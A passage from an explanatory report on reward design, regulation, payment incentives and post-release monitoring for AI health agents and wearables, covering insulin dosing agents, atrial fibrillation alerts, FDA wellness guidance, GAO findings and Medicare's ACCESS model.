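Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also simulated the preferences from the true health reward, with some random error. They note that collecting enough answers from real doctors, who would have to compare pairs of 20-day glucose records, would be prohibitively expensive. Real raters can also correct only the faults they can see. They would notice long periods of high glucose, but a heart rhythm record would not show them which of two patients was going to bleed, so they would have no reason to prefer the other.

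### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha's method reduces the value of an action when there is reason to doubt it. It trains several networks to estimate the action's value and also collects ratings from several people. The score is

μ / [1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)]

where μ is the average estimate, σₘ is the disagreement among the networks, σₕ is the disagreement among the raters, and λ, α and β set how much disagreement counts. Singha used λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5. An action worth 12 with both disagreements at 1 would score 4, so the agent would prefer an action worth 5 on which everyone agreed.

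In the largest grid, the method reduced visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with an ordinary agent. But the average reward was only 1.23, while an agent that walked straight to the goal would have earned about 8. The cautious agent apparently avoided the traps without reliably reaching the goal. Singha also tested the method on simulated walking robots, but not on glucose control.

The test favored the method because the raters were simulated and Singha had programmed one of them to give erratic ratings at the traps, so disagreement marked the places where the reward was wrong. In medicine, raters may agree on a reward that is wrong. Before CAST, many doctors agreed that suppressing extra heartbeats was good for patients, so a method based on disagreement would probably have discounted that goal very little. Discounting is more useful for unusual or noisy readings than for mistakes that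 most experts share.

### Target ranges and lasting doses

An agent that maximizes a marker may push it past the point where more is better. A target range avoids this by giving no extra credit beyond a certain point. *GUIDE* (2026), which describes an agent that recommends actions to people with type 1 diabetes, notes that the field has no standard reward. Its own reward is highest in the middle of the target glucose range and falls steadily toward both limits. An agent with this reward can still gain by adjusting the treatment of someone who is already in range. A constant reward across the range removes that incentive but gives no warning as glucose drifts toward a limit.

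Someone has to choose how heavily to penalize glucose outside the target range. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) penalizes each hour below 70 mg/dL by 3, each hour above 250 by 2 and each hour between 180 and 250 by 1. An hour at 69 therefore counts as much as three hours at 200. Like time in range, this penalty ignores how far glucose strays within each band. The paper's simulation also treats the night as a single eight-hour step and estimates time in each range from ten points between the first and last glucose values. If a real patient's glucose fell from 120 to 50 and recovered to 110 by morning, this reward would not register the low.

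In *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023) give an insulin agent 10 points for each step with glucose between 100 and 150 mg/dL. The agent loses a point if glucose is above 150 and rising, or below 100 and not clearly rising. It loses 100 points, and the run ends, if glucose leaves the range of 70 to 200. It also loses 0.1 times the square of each dose, which is 2.5 points for a 5-unit dose and 0.1 for a 1-unit dose.

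A well-designed reward was not enough. An agent that received only the current glucose level tended to give too much insulin, because earlier doses were still working when it gave the next one. Basu and colleagues therefore added a running total to the agent's information:

Eₜ = λEₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₁

Here a is the dose, E is the amount still acting, and λ is the share that remains after each step. If λ is 0.9, a 5-unit dose counts as 5 units one step after it is given, 4.5 units after two steps, and almost 2 units after ten. With E added and the reward unchanged, the agent spent more time in the target range, and none of its ten test runs ended with glucose too low.

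Basu and colleagues stress that this result, from one virtual patient with no sensor noise, is an observation and not a guarantee. Commercial pumps already track active insulin, but the lesson applies to other drugs. If a blood pressure pill takes weeks to reach its full effect, an agent that adjusts the dose every day could keep raising it in response to readings that were about to improve anyway.

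A target range also has to be set at the right level. ACCORD's intensive group had a target, but more patients died in that group than in the standard group. For markers such as heart rate variability, nobody has shown in trials which range benefits patients, so a developer who set one would mostly be guessing.

### Training and selecting on patient outcomes

The most direct remedy is to reward the agent for outcomes patients want. Riachi and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues trained an agent on hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agent gained 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died. This reward is hard to get wrong, but it arrives only once per patient, so the agent needs much more data to learn which decisions mattered. It also leaves out everything except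 survival, including how long the patient spent in the hospital.

Other researchers added rewards during treatment, based on an organ failure score. Their agent recommended less treatment for the sickest patients. The records contained many very sick patients who had received aggressive treatment and still had poor scores, but hardly any who had not received it. The data therefore associated treatment with low rewards and provided no evidence that withholding it would be worse.

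There is a way to use a marker for guidance without making it the goal. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that intermediate rewards of the following form do not change which policy is best:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can be any score of the patient's state, such as an estimate of risk from blood pressure. The state before the action is s, the state after it is s′, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and an agent improves the marker from 3 to 8. It gains 5 points at once but loses them if the marker falls back to 3. If the designer also sets Φ to zero at the end of every run, all the intermediate rewards add up to −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent did. The marker then helps the agent learn faster, and only the patient outcome determines which policy is best. Riachi and colleagues note that several sepsis studies used intermediate rewards without this form.

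Old medical records are also a poor way to test a new policy, because they show only what happened under the treatment that doctors chose. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions per patient, and doctors made the same choice half the time at each one. Only about 1 in 1,024 patients would have received the agent's treatment throughout, so 100,000 records would contain about 98 exact matches. An agent that acted every five minutes would have almost none. Statisticians can use partial matches, but the estimates then depend heavily on a few patients or on a model of the disease.

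Riachi and colleagues discuss an agent that ordered blood tests in intensive care and lost reward when organ failure worsened. Doctors test very sick patients more often, so frequent testing was associated with worse organ failure in the records. Because of this confounding, the agent could learn that tests were harmful, although they had not caused the organ failure.

For most health agents, the practical compromise is to train on proxies, then use health outcomes to choose between versions. A developer could train a few versions of an agent with different objectives, randomly assign users to one of them or to usual care, and compare strokes, admissions and deaths. Chance has less influence on which version is chosen when there are only two or three than when there are hundreds. The trial has to measure a broad range of outcomes, since ACCORD's intensive group had fewer non-fatal heart attacks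 but more deaths. It would also take as long as the AF screening trials, and the developer might replace the software several times before the trial ended.

### Personal weights and the option of doing nothing

Even if an agent knew the outcomes perfectly, the right recommendation would still depend on how the person values them. By the estimate from LOOP and ARTESiA, anticoagulants would cause about six major bleeds for every four strokes they prevented in people whose AF was found by a monitor. If only these outcomes count, the drug is worth taking for someone who considers a stroke more than 1.5 times as bad as a major bleed. That threshold was about 3 among ARTESiA patients with a risk score below 4 and about 0.5 among those with a score above 4, so the drug would suit nearly everyone in the second group. An agent could ask a person how bad they consider a stroke relative to a major bleed,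 then calculate whether the drug is worth taking.

An agent can't infer these weights from people's behavior when many different sets of weights fit that behavior. Riachi and colleagues describe an attempt to learn from records how intensive-care doctors weighed seven considerations when managing ventilators and sedatives. A policy trained on the learned weights matched the doctors' ventilator decisions 99.6% of the time, and a policy that weighted all seven considerations equally matched them 99.7% of the time, although the two sets of weights were very different. Similarly, an agent that watched someone skip pills would not know whether they feared the side effects or kept forgetting.

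Patients asked for their preferences may not know how they would feel about a stroke. Research so far has mostly not addressed this problem. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) trained an insulin agent on patient preferences alongside a separate safe policy trained to reduce glucose risk. The researchers wrote these preferences themselves, as mathematical functions that rated each part of a record from −1 to +1. The experiment can therefore test whether an agent follows a clear preference, but not whether patients can express one. Keeping the safe policy separate is still sensible, because a patient's wish for fewer corrections at night should not lead to severe hypoglycemia.

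Whatever the weights, the agent should have to compare each action with doing nothing. The blood-test agent did this by estimating how ordering a test would affect organ failure, treatment, information and cost. It recommended the test only if ordering scored better than not ordering on all four, within a tolerance for each. It needed the tolerances because ordering a test nearly always scores worse on cost. The researchers set them so that the agent would order about as many tests as the doctors had. If the doctors had ordered too many, the agent would too.

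Singha suggests a more general rule, in which the agent abstains and leaves the decision to a person when its uncertainty is large compared with the expected benefit. This would suit an agent that was unsure whether an irregular pulse reading came from atrial fibrillation or a loose strap. But an agent can avoid nearly all criticism by always abstaining, so the developer also has to count the cases where it should have acted.

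Doing nothing also means different things for different treatments. When a ring detects a slightly raised heart rate, it means sending no alert. When an insulin pump loses its sensor signal, it means delivering insulin at the usual preset rate. For someone who already takes an anticoagulant, stopping the drug is an action that carries its own risk of stroke.

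## Oversight: regulation, payment and monitoring after release

No US rule requires developers to use any of these safer objectives. Regulators decide what evidence a company needs before it can sell a product, and insurers decide which results they will pay for. Both rely mostly on measurements and ask for little evidence about patient outcomes.

### How US rules classify a wearable

Two watches with the same sensor can fall under different FDA rules, because the FDA classifies a product mainly by its intended use, which it judges from the company's claims, advertising and design. If a company intends a watch to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, the watch is a medical device. If the company intends it only to support a healthy lifestyle and it poses little physical risk, it is a general wellness product, and the FDA does not review it before sale.

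The evidence required for a medical device rises with its risk. Many low-risk devices are exempt from review. For most moderate-risk devices, the company has to show that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. High-risk devices need stricter approval, usually based on clinical trials. None of these routes automatically requires proof that patients live longer or feel better. For example, Apple's validation study for its hypertension notifications measured how many people with high blood pressure the feature detected, but not whether they later had fewer strokes.

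Until this year, the FDA treated blood pressure as a medical measurement. *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), an article by the law firm Covington, explains that in mid-2025 the agency considered any product that estimates blood pressure a medical device, because blood pressure is so closely tied to conditions such as hypertension. In July 2025, the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a fitness wristband maker. MedTech Dive reports that WHOOP's feature estimated blood pressure daily from heart rate and blood flow during sleep.

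FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on January 6, changed this position. A noninvasive sensor can now estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or even glucose as a wellness product, on several conditions. The main ones are that the company:

- does not intend it for diagnosing or managing a disease;
- does not offer it as a substitute for a device the FDA has authorized;
- does not use it to prompt specific medical action;
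- validates any values that resemble those doctors use.

WHOOP modified its feature, and the FDA closed the case on June 17, 2026, according to SGI Europe.

The validation condition is weak. At a town hall for manufacturers, an FDA official said that there are "no specific requirements for validation", although the agency may ask for a summary if the company hasn't published its results. The FDA expects much more of blood pressure monitors regulated as medical devices. *Blood pressure, wearables, and FDA General Wellness Guidance*, an article by the consultancy Hardian Health, describes a draft from January 23 that sets out the clinical evidence for cuffless monitors in detail. Two wristbands could therefore show the same blood pressure reading even if one had much less evidence for its accuracy.

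Martinez (2026), in *When Does a Fitness Tracker Become a Medical Device?*, reports concerns from Jessilyn Dunn, a biomedical engineer at Duke University whose group wants minimum standards for wellness products that produce clinically relevant measurements. One is that a falsely normal reading could delay treatment, because people often recheck an abnormal reading with a cleared device but may accept a normal one.

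A wellness product can also tell its wearer that seeing a doctor may help, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal. It can trigger this message at a clinical threshold, such as a resting heart rate of 100 beats per minute, but can't show that threshold. These restrictions are meant to keep wellness products from diagnosing disease, but they leave the wearer with a vague warning that only an appointment can resolve. The FDA sets no limit on how many of these warnings may be false.

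Unlike medical device makers, companies that sell wellness products don't have to report injuries to the FDA, so the agency might never find out if a falsely normal reading contributed to a stroke. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) adds that the FDA's guidance on these products doesn't specifically address AI, so developers can't always tell whether an AI coach that interprets wearable data counts as a wellness product.

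### European rules

Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation, in force since 2017 and fully applicable since 2021, covers software also depends on the software's intended purpose, and lifestyle and well-being software is excluded. But an independent body must usually check software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment before it is sold, and the manufacturer must keep collecting clinical data afterward. The regulation's definition of clinical benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis, so a company could argue that detecting more AF is itself a benefit, without showing that it prevents strokes.

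The EU's AI Act adds requirements, including risk management and human oversight, for AI in medical devices that need an independent check. The Act entered into force in 2024, but these requirements do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. The Act's bans on a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, have applied since February 2025.

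### What GAO found

In August 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates government programs for Congress, published *Wearable Technologies*, an assessment of the use of wearables in clinical decisions. The report found no wearable on the market that diagnoses or prescribes without a clinician. It did not count closed-loop insulin delivery as fully autonomous, because a doctor sets the range within which the software can adjust the dose.

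Some of the people GAO interviewed in April and May 2025 thought full autonomy was possible but at least five years away. That estimate already looks too long. GAO describes a pilot announced in Utah in January 2026, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew certain prescriptions autonomously. The system doesn't rely on a wearable, but it could be combined with one.

GAO is most critical of monitoring after release. An AI model can become less accurate as patients and diseases change, a problem called model drift. Medical associations told GAO that such failures could go unnoticed for a long time. In July 2025, FDA officials said they had no plans to include digital health technologies in the agency's active surveillance system.

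The assessment mentions false alarms only as something AI might reduce by comparing readings with a person's own baseline. It doesn't discuss overdiagnosis and treats quicker diagnosis as a benefit. It also cites a monitoring program for people with chronic lung disease in which hospitalizations fell by 65% from the year before. That comparison is weak evidence because people often join such programs after an unusually bad year, and many would have improved without the program.

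GAO offers policymakers three options: continue current programs, help clinics integrate wearable data into their work, or encourage medical associations to recommend only devices that pass independent certification. Certification could expose inaccurate sensors and might lead companies to study patient outcomes, but it would not prevent overdiagnosis on its own. GAO did not assess how well any of the options would work.

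### Medicare's payment as an objective

In April 2026, WHOOP (2026) announced that its affiliated medical practice had been selected for ACCESS, Medicare's payment experiment for chronic care. The rules are in CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*, and Milliman, an actuarial firm, lists the payments.

| Track | First-year payment per patient | Results that count | Type |
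|---|---|---|---|
| Early heart and metabolic conditions | $360 | Blood pressure, LDL cholesterol, weight, HbA1c | Markers |
| Diabetes, kidney disease and artery disease | $420 | The same, plus submission of kidney tests for some patients | Markers |
| Chronic muscle and joint pain | $180 | Questionnaires on pain and function | Patient outcomes |
| Depression and anxiety | $180 | Questionnaires on symptoms | Patient outcomes |

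No track bases payment on strokes, falls or deaths. CMS withholds half of the money until the end of the year. If fewer than half of a company's patients meet all their targets in the first year, its payment falls in proportion, but never below half of the full amount.

Suppose a company has 1,000 patients in the $360 track. It earns $360,000 with 500 successes and $288,000 with 400. Each additional success is worth $720 between 250 and 500 successes, and nothing outside that range. The company gains most from patients who are close to their targets and has little reason to work on the hardest cases. This at least reduces the temptation to keep adding drugs when patients respond badly, as doctors did in ACCORD. The effect may weaken in later years, when CMS plans to raise the threshold.

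The payment also favors drugs over coaching. Medicare pays for medicines separately, while the company pays its own coaches. If a patient is two points short of the blood pressure target, another pill may be the company's cheapest way to reach it. The pill may also help the patient, since strong trial evidence supports treating high blood pressure. For HbA1c, however, the company earns the same whether the patient takes a drug that protects the heart or one that only lowers glucose.

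CMS has made some kinds of cheating difficult. Blood pressure readings must come from a validated upper-arm cuff that transmits them directly, so a wristband's estimates don't qualify for payment. Each submission must average at least three readings. Patients must also rest seated first, so a company would have trouble inflating the baseline by measuring them just after they climb the stairs. But some patients' readings will improve without any help. Someone whose pressure averages 140 may join during a bad week at 150, then return to 140 and meet a target of a 10-point fall.

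CMS also monitors for excessive treatment and can remove companies that persistently overtreat. Another of its rules may make overtreatment harder to detect. Companies can lose money if more than 10% of their patients receive certain services elsewhere for the same condition. The rule is meant to avoid paying twice, but the services include 24-hour blood pressure monitoring, which is one of the best ways to check whether a patient has hypertension or is taking too much medicine for it.

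The strongest safeguard is the evaluation, in which CMS randomly assigns eligible people to ACCESS or to a control group that keeps its usual Medicare benefits, at first in a ratio of nine to one. The evaluators will use insurance claims, so they could count strokes and hospital stays as well as markers. With this ratio, they would need about 2,200 deaths for an 80% chance of detecting a 22% rise in mortality, like the one in ACCORD. If 2% of participants die each year, they would have to follow 110,000 people for a year.

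The evaluation compares ACCESS as a whole with usual care, so harm from one company's agent might not show up in the average. People in the control group also become eligible again after 12 months, which would make it harder to detect harm that takes longer to appear.

### Insurers' rewards and companies that refer to themselves

The same markers may soon determine payment for many younger patients. CMS (2026) reports that private insurers with 165 million members have committed to aligning with the ACCESS approach. According to Fierce Healthcare, they include UnitedHealthcare, Cigna and Humana.

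Some insurers also reward customers directly for wearable data. John Hancock, a US life insurer, offers discounts and rewards for recorded exercise. A life insurer has a financial interest in keeping its customers alive, because it pays when they die. But rewards can also save it money by attracting people who were already active, without making anyone healthier.

In a trial published in 2016, Eric Finkelstein and colleagues randomly assigned 800 employees in Singapore to a control group or to one of three groups with activity trackers. One of the tracker groups also earned cash for steps. That group became more active, but the gain disappeared after the payments stopped. The researchers found no improvement in health outcomes such as weight or blood pressure in any group. A permanent reward might sustain the gain, but it could also encourage someone with a sprained ankle to keep walking.

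ACCESS may also give companies that provide care a stronger incentive to send more alerts. CMS (2025) hopes that AI diagnostics will identify people who might benefit from ACCESS. For a wearable maker with its own medical practice, each eligible person it finds could be worth hundreds of dollars in the first year.

ACCESS limits this incentive in two ways. Participating companies and their affiliates can't bill Medicare separately for services to enrolled patients, so they can't profit by ordering their own extra tests. And if a patient joins because of a reported hypertension diagnosis that home readings then contradict, CMS lets the company keep up to two months of payments if it submits those readings, but otherwise the company must repay everything. This gives companies a reason to report false positives. The rule would not help with overdiagnosis, where the readings confirm the diagnosis.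 Neither rule covers a consumer subscription such as the one Oura's members can buy from Counsel Health.

### Matching the evidence to the action

Payment rules can't replace safety testing. The table lists six arrangements that a regulator, payer or developer could combine.

| Arrangement | Failure it would catch | Failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome trial before an agent may refer or treat | A better marker with worse outcomes | Rare harms and changes in later versions |
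| Randomized staged release | Harm from a new alert or version | Harm that appears after the comparison ends |
| Registry of follow-up care | Rising numbers of tests, drugs and procedures | Whether the agent caused them |
| Stopping rule | Continued use after harm becomes visible | Harm that nobody measures |
| Limits on what the agent may do | Extreme doses and untested combinations | Small errors within the limits |
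| Clinician confirmation | Implausible readings and missing context | Overdiagnosis and slow drift |

The evidence a developer needs should depend on how much the agent can do. If the agent only displays a heart rate, evidence that it is accurate is probably enough. If it refers healthy people to doctors, the developer should have evidence on what happens to them afterward. Before an agent changes treatment, the developer should have a trial on patient outcomes, or on a marker that trials have validated for the same treatment in similar patients. Insulin for type 1 diabetes meets this standard reasonably well, but anticoagulants for ten-minute episodes of AF do not.

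US rules, by contrast, depend mainly on what a company says its product is for. But a wellness notification that sends 10,000 people to their doctors has much the same effect as 10,000 referrals.

### Randomizing the alert

Companies can test an agent during its release by randomly choosing who receives a feature first. A large company could do this cheaply, but comparing stroke rates between everyone who has an AF alert feature and everyone who doesn't would require an enormous number of people. In the Apple Heart Study, only 0.5% of participants received a notification. Most strokes would occur in people who were never notified, which would hide the effect on those who were.

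A better design runs the detector silently on everyone and randomizes only the people who trigger it. Half see the alert at once, and the other half receive usual care until the trial ends. If 0.5% of a company's six million users trigger the detector, the trial would have 30,000 participants. At a stroke risk of 1% a year, they would have about 900 strokes in three years, compared with only 318 strokes and embolisms in LOOP. That would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a 17% reduction in strokes.

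Withholding an alert about dangerously low glucose would be unethical. For brief AF, though, experts don't know whether alerts do more good than harm, so a trial that withholds some alerts is easier to justify than sending them to everyone without learning the answer. Participants would have to agree in advance that the company might delay some of their alerts. The company would also need hospital and death records, since a watch can't reliably detect a stroke or a bleed.

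### Registries and stopping rules

Some harms are too rare or too slow to appear in a trial, so a registry should continue after release. Most companies already count detections. A useful registry would also count what happens next per 1,000 people who receive an alert, including appointments, scans, new prescriptions, procedures and complications. In South Korea, the harm from thyroid screening became visible through counts of operations and vocal cord injuries.

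A registry can also detect harm that no single doctor would notice. Suppose a software update leads doctors to prescribe a drug to 12% of patients instead of 10%. A doctor who sees 50 of these patients a month would prescribe it to six instead of five. But among 100,000 patients, there would be 2,000 extra prescriptions. The registry still needs a comparison group, since a new guideline could cause the same rise.

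With a stopping rule, a company decides in advance how much harm would lead it to withdraw a feature. Without one, managers must decide while the feature is earning money, and they can always delay by asking for more data. The rule also has to account for repeated checks. If a company checks its accumulating data ten times and withdraws the feature whenever a result reaches the usual 5% significance level, it has about a 19% chance of withdrawing a harmless feature. Trial statisticians solve this by requiring stronger evidence at early checks.

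Withdrawing a feature should also not abruptly end treatment that people already receive.

### What a reviewing doctor can catch

Many companies present clinician review as the main safeguard, and it catches important errors. Before a consequential decision such as starting an anticoagulant, a doctor can ask about pregnancy, a new medicine or a stomach ulcer, none of which a wristband can detect.

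Having doctors review every alert is difficult at scale. If six million people wear a device that runs one daily check with 99.9% specificity, there will be about 6,000 false alerts a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 500 hours, which would occupy about 63 doctors full time. Ten independent checks would require more than 600 doctors. A company under cost pressure would probably shorten the reviews or let software clear most of the alerts.

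Doctors also become less attentive when most warnings are unimportant. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts in hospitals and clinics and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. Doctors were right to ignore many of them, but the habit makes them more likely to miss an alert that matters.

Reviewers may also trust the software too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A reviewer should therefore record an opinion before seeing the agent's advice, at least in a random sample of cases.

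Fear of liability may lead reviewers to overtreat patients. In an example from GAO, a wearable detects an irregular heartbeat, a doctor finds no heart condition, and the patient later has a heart attack. No one knows whether the doctor would be liable, so doctors may feel safer ordering another scan. A doctor employed by the company that sent the alert has a further reason to agree with it.

Review is weakest against harm that builds up from many small actions, such as the simulated insulin doses that looked normal while glucose rose far too high. Under ACCESS, a patient's own doctor can bill for reviewing updates from the company, according to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*. Medicare will pay for this only once every four months, and an agent that gave advice daily would have acted about 120 times in that time. The doctor would learn more from a chart of the patient's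 whole course than from any single recommendation.

Even a perfect reviewer can't identify overdiagnosis in an individual. A doctor can correctly confirm that a patient has atrial fibrillation, but neither the doctor nor the reviewer can tell whether it would ever have caused a stroke.

### The case against strict rules

A rule that delays an effective monitoring program by five years can also lead to avoidable deaths. In a German trial published in 2018, Friedrich Koehler and colleagues gave half of 1,571 people with heart failure home devices that sent daily readings to a center staffed around the clock. The death rate was 7.9 per 100 patients a year in the monitored group, compared with 11.3 in the other group. An earlier American trial of automated telephone monitoring had found no benefit, so the German result doesn't apply to every kind of monitoring.

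Suppose a million people would use a new AI agent for managing blood pressure, and 1% of them normally die each year. If the agent lowered systolic pressure by 10 points and worked as well as the drugs in past trials, it would prevent about 1,300 deaths a year. If it instead raised deaths by 22%, as intensive glucose lowering did in the ACCORD trial, it would cause 2,200 extra deaths a year. If these were the only two possible outcomes, releasing it to everyone would save lives on average as long as the chance of harm was below 37%. Developers of blood pressure agents could reasonably argue that the chance is much lower. The argument is weaker for an agent that targets a marker with no trial evidence, because the expected benefit is smaller too.

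Poor access to doctors strengthens the case for releasing agents early. A 2025 survey by the staffing company AMN Healthcare found that new patients in large US cities waited about a month for an appointment. For someone who can't get one, the alternative to an imperfect agent may be no care at all. Strict rules could also leave people with general chatbots that have had even less testing, and GAO warns that costly certification could favor large companies over new ones.

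Randomized staged release answers part of this objection, because half of the users get the agent immediately and the rest get it as soon as the evidence supports it. The FDA is also trying a compromise in a pilot called TEMPO. It plans to let selected digital devices into ACCESS without enforcing some FDA requirements, while it collects data on the devices' risks and benefits. The data would be much more informative if the FDA compared each device's users with a randomized control group.

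The remaining objection is that software changes faster than trials such as LOOP can finish. The FDA already lets device makers get advance approval for planned software changes, but they can't plan for every change.

A trial can avoid much of this problem by testing a rule for action instead of a particular version of the software. For example, it could test whether people benefit from an anticoagulant after a sensor detects more than an hour of atrial fibrillation. The answer would depend mainly on the patients and the drug, so it would remain useful when the software changed. A new version would need only a short study to show that it finds the same kind of patients and recommends the same treatment. If the new version detected shorter episodes or treated younger people, the old trial would no longer be enough.
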